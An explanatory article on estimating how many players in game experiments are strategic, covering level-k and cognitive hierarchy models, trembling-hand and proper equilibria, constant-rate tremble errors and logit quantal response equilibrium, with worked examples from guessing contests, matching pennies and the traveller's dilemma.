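# Noise, quantal response and bias in game experiments: estimating how many players are strategic

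## Strategic and non-strategic choices, and why an error model is needed

Game theory is the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. Experimental economists have people play such games for real money and compare their choices with the theory's predictions, which often fit poorly. Some participants think about what their opponents will do and act on their conclusions, while others don't consider their opponents at all. Many choices fit neither description neatly, because people miscalculate, lose interest, press the wrong key or care about something other than the money.

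To estimate how many players were strategic, an analyst needs a prediction of what a strategic player would do and an error model, which gives the probability of each departure from that prediction. The error model largely determines which departures count as a strategic player's mistakes and which count as signs that the player was not strategic, so two analysts who apply different error models to the same data can reach quite different estimates.

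### The contest to guess two thirds of the average

A simple game introduces most of the ideas. Each member of a group writes down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, and the others get nothing. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this version with 67 students, in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13).

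Suppose a player believes the others' numbers will average 60. The best response to a belief is the action with the highest expected payoff if the belief is true, which here is a number close to 40.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player best responds to what the others actually do, so nobody gains by changing their choice alone. The contest has only one, in which everybody chooses zero. Suppose the highest number anyone chooses, k, is above zero. The average cannot exceed k, so two thirds of the average is below k, and whoever chose k would have done better with a smaller number. A player can also reach zero by elimination. No number above 66.7 can do better than 66.7. If everyone sees that, no number above 44.4 makes sense, then none above 29.6, and so on down to zero.

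None of Nagel's 67 students chose zero in the first round. The average was 36.73, and 10% of them picked a number above 67, which the first step of elimination rules out. Given what the others did, the best choice was about 25, so a player who trusted the theory and chose zero would have lost to one who correctly guessed how people behave.

### Levels of reasoning

Nagel proposed that people start from 50 and take a small number of steps. This idea grew into the level-k model. A level-0 player does not think about the others and either picks at random, which gives 50 on average, or picks a number that stands out. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is level-0 and chooses two thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is level-1 and chooses about 22, and level-3 leads to about 15. (These figures are very slightly too high, because a player's own number enters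 the average. With 16 players, the exact reply to an average of 50 among the other 15 is 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that anyone worked this out.)

Almost half of Nagel's first-round choices fell near the first two steps, 33 and 22 (in the ranges 30 to 37 and 20 to 25), while at most a tenth fell at the third step or beyond. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) later gathered some 7,900 entries to contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* for *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*. The most popular numbers were again 33 and 22, together with the equilibrium at the bottom of the scale.

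In 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players respond to a mix of all the levels below their own. Levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the only number to estimate is the average level in the population, for which they recommended 1.5. With that average, a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are level-0 and 60% are level-1, expects an average choice of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and chooses 26.7, compared with 22 in the level-k model.

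Either way, the predictions are a handful of exact numbers, and a large part of the choices lie somewhere else.

### Likelihood, and what one stray choice does to it

Analysts usually fit such a model by maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the values of the unknown quantities, such as the share of level-1 players, that maximize the probability of the model producing exactly the choices people made. This probability is called the likelihood. If players choose independently, it is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each observed choice. Counting how often the model's top prediction is correct would be simpler, but it ignores how much probability the model gave to the other choices.

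Suppose four players choose 33, 33, 22 and 40, and a model assumes that half of all players are level-1, half are level-2 and nobody errs. With predictions rounded to whole numbers, the probabilities of these choices are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their product, the likelihood of the data, is 0. Any other mix of level-1 and level-2 players also gives the 40 a probability of zero. Because the likelihood is zero for every mix, the analyst cannot use it to estimate the shares, even though the other three choices match the model's predictions.

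If each player instead has a one-in-ten chance of writing down a random whole number from 0 to 100, the 40 has a probability of about 0.001, and the likelihood with equal shares is roughly 9 in 100,000. Raising the share of level-1 players to two thirds increases the likelihood to about 11 in 100,000. Both likelihoods are tiny, but the analyst can compare them and so begin to estimate the shares.

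This problem is common. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) pooled ten published data sets, with 142 games and 13,863 choices. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave probability zero to some action that at least one person took. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore had to add a probability of choosing at random, estimated from the data, before they could score the equilibrium prediction.

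Including level-0 players who choose uniformly at random gives every number some probability, so the likelihood never falls to zero. But the model must then attribute every choice that no higher level predicts to a level-0 player. The Poisson version of the cognitive hierarchy has this problem because its higher levels never err. When Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated the average level from their pooled data, they got between 0.51 and 0.59, far below the recommended 1.5. In a Poisson distribution, an average of 1.5 implies that 22% of players are level-0, while their estimates imply 55% to 60%. Some of that gap may well come from ordinary errors by people who were thinking about their opponents.

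A model cannot always attribute stray choices to level-0 players. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) points out that researchers often treat level-0 only as a belief held by level-1 players and assume that no real players are level-0. If such a model also leaves out errors, a single choice that none of its remaining levels predicts is enough to reject it.

### Reading a choice the model did not predict

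No level predicts an entry of 100 in a newspaper contest, and such an entry has practically no chance of winning. Perhaps the reader meant 10 and added a zero. That would be a slip, and its likelihood doesn't depend on how much it reduces the reader's expected payoff.

Other errors are less likely the more they lower a player's chance of winning. Someone with a rough idea of where the average will fall might easily write 24 instead of 22, since both have a similar chance of winning, but would hardly write 100. If errors work this way, 24 is a plausible mistake by a strategic player, but 100 is not.

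A player may also follow a non-strategic rule. When a German school class entered the *Spektrum* contest together, about half the pupils at first wanted to send in their favourite numbers. A pupil who does this chooses as intended, without considering the opponents, so the choice is not an error.

Biases are harder to sort, because they can affect both people who think about their opponents and people who don't. The *Financial Times* explained its rules with an example in which 20 was the winning number, and entries above 50 were much less common there than in the other two contests. Nagel and colleagues suspected that the example had led readers to choose lower numbers. A reader who chose 20 because of the example is indistinguishable from a level-2 player who rounds down.

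Some players want something the model leaves out. One *Expansión* reader emailed friends asking them to enter 100 and to pass the request on, so that the average would rise and the reader could win with a high number. The friends' entries look like noise, but they may have been doing a favour, and the reader who organised them had thought harder about the average than most. Nagel found another case in sessions where the target was four thirds of the average and 100 soon became the winning choice. Some students who chose other numbers wrote that a share of the split prize was too small to be worth giving the obvious answer.

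A model can fail to predict some choices only because it includes too few types. Nagel and colleagues read 50 comments from *Spektrum* entrants who had described the full chain of reasoning down to the equilibrium. Of these entrants, 21 chose 0 or 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers, mostly below 10, which the researchers interpreted as allowing for readers who would not follow the chain to its end. If that is right, these 29 were strategic, but a model that stops at level-3 has no type that describes them.

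The analyst sees only the number a player chose. The player still counts as strategic if the analyst treats that number as a slip or as an error that barely lowers the payoff, but not if the analyst attributes it to a rule about favourite numbers.

### Three meanings of "strategic"

Studies that report a share of strategic players define "strategic" differently. Many count a player as strategic if the player's choice matches a prediction for level-1 or higher. A stricter definition requires that the player formed a belief about the others and responded to it. Some researchers instead test whether a player can best respond when asked to, which requires separate tasks.

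A recent experiment on the guessing contest suggests that a player can make the matching choice without holding the belief, or hold the belief and choose differently. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, put 72 participants at the University of Virginia into teams of two. Each person proposed a number and wrote a message to persuade their teammate, before seeing anything the teammate had written. Either member's final number could become the team's entry, so participants had an incentive to explain their reasoning. Research assistants then worked out the lowest and highest level that fitted each message, first from the message alone and then from the message and the number together.

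The average proposal was 36.56, and the proposals did not differ significantly from Nagel's first-round data. Eleven people, or 15%, were level-0 on both the lowest and the highest reading. Nagel and colleagues had fitted a statistical model to 86 laboratory choices, mostly from Nagel's own sessions, and assigned 34% of them to a uniform level-0 group. The estimated share of non-strategic players was thus more than twice as high when the analyst had only the numbers, even though the choices were very similar. The 15% is probably too low, since it leaves out everyone whose message was ambiguous, and only 35 of the 72 messages contained a starting belief that the assistants could record. Even so, the uniform group very likely includes some people who were thinking about their opponents.

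The recorded beliefs show one way this can happen. On average these participants expected players who do not reason about others to choose 57.57, well above the 50 that the standard model assumes. Two thirds of 57.57 is 38. Someone who held that belief and responded to it perfectly would miss the level-1 prediction of 33, and an analyst who counts only matches would put the miss down to error or to level-0. (How to describe level-0 players is a large subject of its own.)

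A level-2 player may stop at 22 because they expect the others to stop at 33, or because a further step is too hard. Jin (2021), in *Does level-k behavior imply level-k thinking?*, used games in which players at a given level needed one extra step of reasoning to best respond, and found that more than half of the level-2 and level-3 players could not manage it. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, interpret recent experiments as showing that beliefs, rather than limits on ability, often determine the observed level. Both explanations can hold for different players in the same experiment, so an observed level is weak evidence of how many steps a player could have taken.

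For the question of how many players are strategic, belief is the meaning that matters, and level-1 is where it causes the most trouble. In the guessing contest, a player can reach 33 by taking the middle of the scale and multiplying by the fraction in the instructions, with no thought for anyone else. The same thing happens in games with payoff tables. Suppose a player can choose Up or Down, a partner chooses Left or Right, and the player's own payoffs are these:

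| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 70 | 20 |
| Down | 40 | 40 |

A level-1 player assumes that Left and Right are equally likely, expects 45 from Up and 40 from Down, and plays Up. Someone who averages each row out of habit also plays Up, as does an optimist who wants the highest payoff, 70. If the partner earns more from Right whichever row the player chooses, a level-2 player expects Right and plays Down. A pessimist who only wants to avoid the lowest payoff, 20, also plays Down.

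For this reason some researchers do not count level-1 as strategic at all. In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018) count a player as strategic only if the player's behaviour responds to changes in the other players' payoffs as well as the player's own. The level-1 player in the table above fails this test, because that player chooses Up however the partner's payoffs change. In *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000) also classed level-1 players as non-strategic, calling them "Naïve" and listing them with optimists, pessimists and altruists.

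In their results, the share of strategic players depends heavily on whether level-1 players count as strategic. Students at the University of Arizona played 18 games on a screen that hid the payoffs until the player clicked on them, so the researchers could record what each student looked up. Based on choices alone, they classified more than 70% of the students as strategic, though these games could not separate level-1 players from optimists. When they added the record of clicks, level-1 and level-2 players each made up nearly half of the students. The researchers don't count level-1 players as strategic, so by their definition roughly half of the students were. An analyst who treats every level-1 choice as a response to a belief would classify nearly all of them as strategic.

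## Errors of constant probability: trembles

Slips, such as writing 100 instead of 10, are the simplest errors to model. With some small probability, the player takes a random action instead of the intended one. Game theorists call this a tremble. The term goes back to the economist Reinhard Selten, who was trying to solve a problem in pure theory.

### Trembles in equilibrium theory

Many games have several Nash equilibria, and some of them are implausible. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. (A, A) is a Nash equilibrium. So is (B, B), because a player whose partner is certain to choose B gets 0 either way. But B is never better than A and is sometimes worse, so it is hard to see why anyone would choose it.

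Selten addressed this problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) by analysing a perturbed game in which nobody has full control of their choices. Each player must give every action at least some small probability, say 1%. A partner who intends to choose B will now choose A at least 1% of the time, so A has an expected payoff of at least 0.01, while B still gives 0. Both players therefore choose A as often as the rules allow, which is 99% of the time. If the minimum falls to 0.1%, they choose A 99.9% of the time, and as it shrinks towards zero their behaviour approaches (A, A). An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if equilibria of perturbed games approach it in this way for at least one sequence of shrinking minimums. By this definition, (A, A) is trembling-hand perfect but (B, B) is not.

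Selten was mainly concerned with games in which players move in turn. A firm might threaten a ruinous price war if a rival enters its market. If the rival believes the threat and stays out, the firm never has to act on it, so the threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium even if the firm would lose by carrying it out. Selten's earlier concept, subgame perfection, excluded threats like this one but still allowed some other bad plans for parts of a game that are never reached. When players tremble, every part of the game has some chance of being reached, so a bad plan for any part lowers the player's expected payoff.

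Perfection allows any pattern of trembles, however odd, and in 1978 Roger Myerson showed why this matters. Take the same game and add a third action, C. Both players always receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| C | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Adding C makes (B, B) perfect, although it ought to make no difference because C is never better than B. Suppose a partner who intends B trembles to A 1% of the time and to C 1% of the time. A then has an expected payoff of 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and B has −0.07. B is now the best response, and it remains so for smaller trembles, as perfection requires.

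Myerson's proper equilibrium excludes the equilibrium in which both players choose B, because it makes more harmful mistakes rarer. If one action has a lower expected payoff than another, the player may choose the worse action at most a small fraction as often as the better one, and the analyst then lets that fraction shrink to zero. When both players intend B, a tremble to A leaves the player's payoff unchanged and a tremble to C lowers it by 7. If the fraction is one hundredth and players tremble to A 1% of the time, they tremble to C at most 0.01% of the time. The expected payoff is then at least 0.0091 from A and at most zero from B, so a player would switch to A.

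*Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that Myerson's definition gives no reason why severe mistakes should be so much rarer than harmless ones. That may not matter much for Myerson's purpose. As Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) explain, concepts like his try to make precise the intuition that some Nash equilibria are unreasonable prescriptions for play. They select among equilibria and do not estimate how often anyone errs. In the two-action game, the trembles go to zero in the limit and the prediction is that everybody chooses A, so the data have zero likelihood if even one player chooses B.

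### Estimating a tremble rate

To use trembles as an error model, the analyst keeps them at a positive size and estimates that size from the data. With probability 1 − ε the player takes the predicted action. With probability ε, the tremble rate, the player picks uniformly at random among all m actions, including the predicted one. The predicted action therefore has probability 1 − ε + ε/m, and each of the others has probability ε/m. If a player makes n choices and x of them match the prediction, the likelihood is

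L(ε) = (1 − ε + ε/m)ˣ × (ε/m)ⁿ⁻ˣ

This is largest when the probability of the predicted action equals the observed fraction of matches, x/n. Solving for ε gives

ε = (m / (m − 1)) × (n − x)/n

as long as the player matches the prediction at least as often as chance would.

Suppose a player faces 20 games with ten options each and makes the predicted choice in 14. The formula gives ε = (10/9) × (6/20) = 1/3. This is higher than the 30% miss rate because a random choice among ten options matches the prediction a tenth of the time. The estimate implies about 6.7 trembles in the 20 games, of which about 0.7 matched the prediction by chance.

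With only two options per game, the same 14 matches give ε = 0.6, because half of all random choices now match the model's prediction. The matches are also much weaker evidence that the player was following the model at all. The fitted model makes the data only about five times as likely as pure random choice does, compared with about 930 million times with ten options.

The likelihood depends only on how many choices match the prediction, so a miss counts the same whether the player gave up almost none or nearly all of the possible payoff.

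Costa-Gomes and colleagues used this error model in their study of 18 games, with a separate tremble rate for each type of player. For most types the estimated rate was between 16% and 29%, so in a game with two options these players made their type's choice 86% to 92% of the time. The researchers considered these tremble rates reasonably low for people seeing each game for the first time.

The exception was a type called D1, which they counted as strategic. A D1 player rules out any action that is always worse for the partner than another of the partner's actions, and treats the partner's remaining actions as equally likely. In the main sessions, D1 players made their type's choice only 47% of the time in games with four options, which implies a tremble rate of about 70%. The model had no type that chose at random, so a student who did would have been counted as a very error-prone member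 of another type. A few such students may have been counted as D1, and if so, the estimated share of strategic players was too high. When the researchers fitted choices and the record of clicks together, D1 disappeared from the estimates.

The model partly protects against this problem. As a type's tremble rate rises, each matching choice becomes weaker evidence that a player belongs to that type, and at a rate of 100% it provides no evidence.

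### When trembles and level-0 players look the same

Suppose a model includes level-0 players, who choose uniformly at random, and strategic players, who also choose uniformly at random when they tremble. If each person makes only one choice, as in a newspaper contest, the analyst can estimate what fraction of all choices was random, but not how much of that fraction came from each group.

If 40% of choices were random, perhaps 40% of players were level-0 and the strategic players never trembled. Perhaps there were no level-0 players and the tremble rate was 40%. Or perhaps a quarter of players were level-0 and the rest trembled 20% of the time, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. All three explanations fit the data equally well, so the strategic share could be anything from 60% to 100%, and a larger sample would not narrow that range.

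Several choices from each person do help to distinguish strategic players from level-0 players. With ten options, a strategic player who trembles 20% of the time will match the prediction in about 16 of 20 games, and a level-0 player in about two. This is one reason experimenters have people play many different games without feedback. Using 18 choices from each student, Costa-Gomes and colleagues could assign 38 of the 45 students in their main sessions to a single type with at least 90% probability.

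### Trembles and other errors in individual choice

Economists who study choices between gambles have compared trembles with other error models more thoroughly than game theorists have. Their setting is simpler because there is no opponent, so the analyst does not have to guess at anyone's beliefs.

Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, introduced a constant error rate instead of just counting the responses that were consistent with a theory. Suppose a theory predicts that someone will choose the safer gamble in all three questions, and people choose the other gamble by mistake 20% of the time. The probability of choosing the riskier gamble only in the last question is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, while the probability of choosing the safer gamble only in the first is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. Neither pattern is fully consistent with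 the theory, but the first is less damaging to it because it is four times as likely if the theory is true.

Harless and Camerer applied the method to 23 data sets and suggested that it might also suit tests of equilibrium refinements, such as Selten's and Myerson's. A year later, in *An error rate analysis of experimental data testing Nash refinements* (1995), they reanalysed experiments in which earlier researchers had judged refinements by the proportion of choices consistent with them. The error-rate analysis reversed the earlier conclusions from the same data because it treated the inconsistent choices differently.

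(Their error rate is the chance of giving the wrong answer. When there are two options, the tremble rate ε is twice as large, because half of all trembles land on the right answer. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe their own rates as comparable to those of Camerer and Harless, but the two sets of figures are not on the same scale.)

Neither study tested whether the error rate is constant. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, compared a constant error rate with a "white noise" model, in which people slightly misjudge each gamble's value and choose whichever seems better. Under white noise, mistakes are common when two gambles are almost equally good and rare when one is much better. The data came from 80 people who each answered the same 100 questions twice, several days apart, and played one question from each occasion for real money.

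Whether white noise or a constant error fitted better depended on the assumed theory of preferences. In the first session, white noise fitted better for 49 of the 80 people if the analyst assumed that they maximized expected utility. The constant error fitted better for 56 if the analyst assumed instead that they distorted probabilities in a particular way. After a penalty for extra parameters, this second combination fitted best for 27 people, more than any of the other 17 combinations that Carbone and Hey tried.

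The results differed from person to person too. When Carbone and Hey pooled both sessions, one error model fitted better by a statistically significant margin for 53 people, where chance alone would have produced about four. White noise was better for 32 of them and the constant error for 21. Carbone and Hey concluded that choosing one error model for everybody would be seriously misleading. The constant error may have done slightly better than these figures suggest, because its likelihood moves in steps as the parameters change and their search program was not guaranteed to find the maximum.

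An analyst can also combine error models. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, added a third candidate, random preference, in which people's tastes vary from one question to the next but they always choose correctly given their tastes at that moment. The best-fitting model combined random preference with a tremble. Varying tastes can explain why someone takes a risk in one question and avoids a similar one later, but not why they would choose a gamble that is worse whatever their tastes. The tremble gives such choices a small probability. Trembles became less frequent as people gained experience, so the error rate was constant across questions but not over time.

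### Where a constant error rate fails

A tremble is a good model of accidents unrelated to the payoffs. Someone who is briefly distracted, or clicks without reading, may choose any option. Even then, the options may not be equally likely, since a misplaced click is more likely to land on the next button than on one across the screen.

Accidents probably cannot explain the high error rates in many experiments. The students in Costa-Gomes and colleagues' study had passed a test on the rules, played four practice rounds and had to confirm every decision, yet most types still had tremble rates of 16% or more. Some of these errors were probably misjudgements, whose frequency should depend on how hard the game is and how much is at stake. Carbone and Hey note that experiments regularly produce more errors on some kinds of question than on others.

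The clearest sign that the tremble model fails is that players make mistakes that lose them little far more often than mistakes that lose them a lot. Suppose 100 people face the same three options, with expected payoffs of 50, 48 and 10, and 70 choose the first, 25 the second and 5 the third. The best-fitting tremble rate is 45%, which predicts 15 choices of each inferior option. If both mistakes were equally likely, 30 errors would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 5 in only about one in 3,000 samples.

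This check depends on calculating expected payoffs from the beliefs the players actually held. If some of the 25 expected their opponents to do something else, the second option may have been their best response rather than a mistake.

Ignoring how much each error reduces a player's payoff can also distort the estimated share of strategic players. Suppose the analyst of a guessing contest assumes that level-0 and level-2 players are equally common, that level-2 players choose 22 and that their tremble rate is 10%. A level-0 player is then ten times as likely as a level-2 player to write any other number, so someone who writes 24 has a 91% chance of being level-0, as does someone who writes 100. Under a logit choice rule, errors that reduce the payoff more are rarer, so strategic players would mostly make small errors like 24. If they do, the analyst will misclassify many of them as non-strategic.

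## Errors that depend on their cost: quantal response equilibrium

Psychologists modelled how errors depend on the difference between options long before game theorists did. When people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two sounds is louder, they choose almost at random if the difference is small and make fewer mistakes as it grows. Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959 developed theories of choice from such experiments (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey 2018, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*). Economists later replaced brightness and loudness with payoffs, so that people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey 1995) applied this idea to games.

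### The logit formula

Suppose a player has a belief about the opponent and so can work out an expected payoff for each action. In the model, a random disturbance raises or lowers each of these payoffs, and the player takes the action that looks best afterwards. The disturbance might be a miscalculation, a lapse of attention or a taste that the analyst cannot observe. With two actions worth π₁ and π₂, and disturbances ε₁ and ε₂, the player takes the first action if

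π₁ + ε₁/λ > π₂ + ε₂/λ

The precision, λ, determines how much the disturbances affect the player's choice. When λ is very large, they have little effect, and the player almost always best responds. As λ approaches zero, they outweigh the payoffs, and all actions become equally likely.

Analysts normally assume that the disturbances are independent draws from a single distribution. (If the disturbances can follow any pattern, the model can reproduce any data, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*.) Normally distributed disturbances give the probit model. The more common logit model uses a slightly skewed distribution, the extreme value distribution, because it leads to a simple formula. If action a has an expected payoff of u(a), the player chooses it with probability

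P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b, including a itself.

Luce's own rule had no exponentials. It set the probability of an action equal to its payoff divided by the sum of all the payoffs. That rule can give negative probabilities when a payoff is negative. Its predictions also change if everyone receives an extra dollar whatever they do, although the dollar doesn't affect anyone's incentives. In the logit formula, only differences between payoffs matter. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the player chooses it 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 88% of the time when λ is 2. If it is worth 5 more, the player chooses it 99% of the time even when λ is 1. No action has a probability of zero, so, as with trembles, one stray choice cannot rule the model out.

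The logit formula does not always fit better than a tremble. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 people chose an option worth 50, 25 chose one worth 48 and 5 chose one worth 10. With the best-fitting λ, about 0.064, the logit model predicts 51, 45 and 4. A tremble rate of 45% predicts 70, 15 and 15, and makes the data about three and a half times as likely as the logit model does. To allow for the five people who gave up 40, λ must be so low that a difference of 2 hardly affects anyone's choice, so the logit model predicts far too many choices of the second option.

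### Players who expect each other's errors

In a game, the opponents also make errors, and how often they make each error depends on what they expect. McKelvey and Palfrey handled this by assuming that everyone's beliefs are correct. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player makes a quantal response to the others' actual choice probabilities, errors included. These probabilities are a fixed point, meaning that if players hold them as beliefs, the quantal response formula gives the same probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE exists and that the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as errors disappear.

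The best-known example is matching pennies with unequal prizes. Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. In each cell, Row's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants to match (Up with Left, Down with Right) and Column wants to avoid a match. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players randomize. Each will randomize only if their two actions have the same expected payoff. Column is indifferent if Row plays Up half the time. Row is indifferent if Column plays Left one time in ten, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1.

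For the QRE, let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up is worth 9q to Row and Down is worth 1 − q, a difference of 10q − 1. For Column, Left is worth 1 − p and Right is worth p, a difference of 1 − 2p. The logit formula then gives two equations:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p)))

When λ is 1, an analyst can solve the equations by repeated substitution. If Row expects Column to play Left half the time, Row plays Up 98% of the time. Column, expecting that, plays Left 28% of the time. Row responds by playing Up 85% of the time, and Column responds to that by playing Left 33% of the time. After a few more rounds, the probabilities settle at 89% for Up and 31% for Left.

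This differs from the Nash prediction mainly in how Row reacts to the prize of 9. With a prize of 1, both players would choose each action half the time in both the Nash equilibrium and the QRE. Raising the prize to 9 does not change Row's Nash probabilities, because they only have to keep Column indifferent and Column's payoffs are the same. In the QRE, Row leans towards Up because it now pays more. Column anticipates this and shifts towards Right, but also makes errors and still plays Left 31% of the time. Up therefore remains better for Row, with an expected payoff of 2.8 against 0.7 for Down.

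The predictions for other values of λ are less obvious:

| λ | Probability of Up | Probability of Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Row plays Up 80% of the time both when λ is 0.4 and when it is 3. An analyst would therefore need Column's choices as well as Row's to tell very noisy players from fairly precise ones.

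### Computing an equilibrium

Repeated substitution worked at λ = 1, but it fails at λ = 3. Row's probability of Up jumps back and forth between almost 1 and 0.17 and never approaches the solution of 0.80. A safer method starts from λ = 0, where everyone chooses uniformly at random, and follows the equilibrium in small steps as λ rises. Turocy (2016) explains this method in *Doing statistical game theory* and warns against repeated substitution. He says estimation is practical for games with up to about 100 strategies in total.

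Some games have several QREs at the same λ. Suppose two players each choose high or low effort. Low effort earns 0.6 whatever the other player does, while high effort earns 1.2 if the other also chooses it and 0.2 if not. Both choosing high and both choosing low are Nash equilibria. At λ = 0 each player chooses high half the time, so high effort earns 0.7 on average. This is more than low effort earns, so the path of QREs that starts at λ = 0 leads to the equilibrium in which both choose high. Other QREs lie near the low-effort equilibrium when λ is large, and an analyst who follows only the path from zero will miss them. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes an estimation method that can handle games with several QREs.

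### Games in which players take turns

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends the model to games with sequential moves. McKelvey and Palfrey treated each decision as a separate quantal response and worked backwards from the end of the game. Every part of the game has some chance of being reached, as with Selten's trembles, but here the chance depends on how much each mistake lowers the player's payoff.

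They applied it to the centipede game, among others. Two players take turns to end the game or pass. The first player can end it at once and receive 40 cents, leaving 10 for the other. Each pass doubles both amounts and swaps them, so the second player can then take 80 and leave 20. At the fourth and last decision, the second player chooses between taking 320 and passing, which gives them 160 and the first player 640. A player who never errs would take the 320. Anticipating this, the first player would take at the third decision, and by the same reasoning should take the 40 cents at the start. In McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 experiment, only 7% did. Among players who reached the later decisions, 38% took at the second, 64% at the third and 75% at the fourth.

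Goeree and colleagues fit these data with a version of Luce's rule. In the fitted model, the second player takes 69% of the time at the last decision. Passing at the third decision is therefore worth about 253 cents on average to the first player, who has a 31% chance of collecting 640, while taking is worth 160. The model predicts take rates of 16%, 27%, 37% and 69% across the four decisions, so it reproduces the rise but badly underestimates how often people took at the third. It also counts every pass at the last decision as a mistake, although some players may have wanted the other player to have the 640 cents.

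### Experiments with matching pennies

In 1995 Jack Ochs published an experiment on a game like the one above, with a prize of 4 instead of 9. In the Nash equilibrium, Row chooses Up 50% of the time and Column chooses Left 20% of the time. Over the first 48 of 52 periods, divided into three equal blocks, Row players chose Up 53%, 57% and 61% of the time, and Column players chose Left 37%, 39% and 30% of the time. All six figures are above the Nash equilibrium, as QRE predicts. But the best-fitting QRE for the first block overstates how often Row players chose Up, giving 61.5% instead of 53%.

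In 2008, Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura ran a larger experiment in which each participant played one of twelve variants of matching pennies (Bland 2023, *Computing logit Quantal Response Equilibrium*). In the first variant, the Nash equilibrium puts the probability of Up at 0.09 and of Left at 0.91, and the observed frequencies were 0.08 and 0.69. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, estimate λ at 1.23 for this game, which implies a QRE of about 0.04 and 0.67. QRE explains why Column players chose Left much less often than the Nash equilibrium predicts, but the Nash prediction is closer for Row players.

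A large share of Up choices in Ochs's game is not strong evidence that people anticipate each other's errors. A level-1 Row player, who assumes that Column picks at random, expects 2 from Up and 0.5 from Down, so always plays Up. A few such players among others who chose each action equally often would produce the same own-payoff effect. Column's choices are more informative, because Column's only reason to favour Right is the expectation that Row will favour Up.

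### The traveller's dilemma

Changes to a single payoff have an even larger effect in the traveller's dilemma. Suppose two players each submit a claim of 80 to 200 cents. If the claims are equal, both players receive that amount. If they differ, the player who claimed less receives the lower claim plus a bonus of R, and the other receives the lower claim minus a penalty of R. As long as R is more than one cent, each player wants to claim one cent less than the other. The only Nash equilibrium for any such R is for both to claim 80 cents.

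Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999), in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, varied R and found that claims stayed high when it was small and fell towards the minimum when it was large. Errors that depend on their cost can explain this. Players aren't sure what the other will claim. A player who raises their claim by a cent gains a cent if the other still claims more. If the increase takes them past the other's claim, they lose the bonus and pay the penalty, which costs about 2R. When R is small, claiming too much costs little, so many people do it, and their high claims make it worthwhile for others to claim more. When R is large, the same feedback pushes claims down.

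But a level-1 player also responds to R, even without considering that the opponent might do the same. If the opponent's claim is equally likely to be any amount from 80 to 200, the best claim is 200 − 2R, which is 180 when R is 10 and 100 when R is 50.

In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca separated these two influences by changing each player's R independently. The change in a player's own R accounted for the whole effect of changing both. QRE also predicts that a player will claim less when only the opponent's R rises, because the opponent will then claim less. They report this fall only for players whose own R was low. Their results suggest that people respond more to the cost of their own mistakes than to their opponent's incentives.

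A related experiment tested QRE on new data, with λ set at 0.12, the value the researchers had estimated from the traveller's dilemma. Two firms chose prices between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sold one unit. The firm with the higher price had to match it and sold 0.2 units in the first treatment and 0.8 in the second. Since either firm can gain by slightly undercutting its rival, the Nash equilibrium is 60 in both treatments. Goeree and colleagues report that prices averaged about 68 in the first treatment and 121 in the second. QRE predicted 78 and 128.

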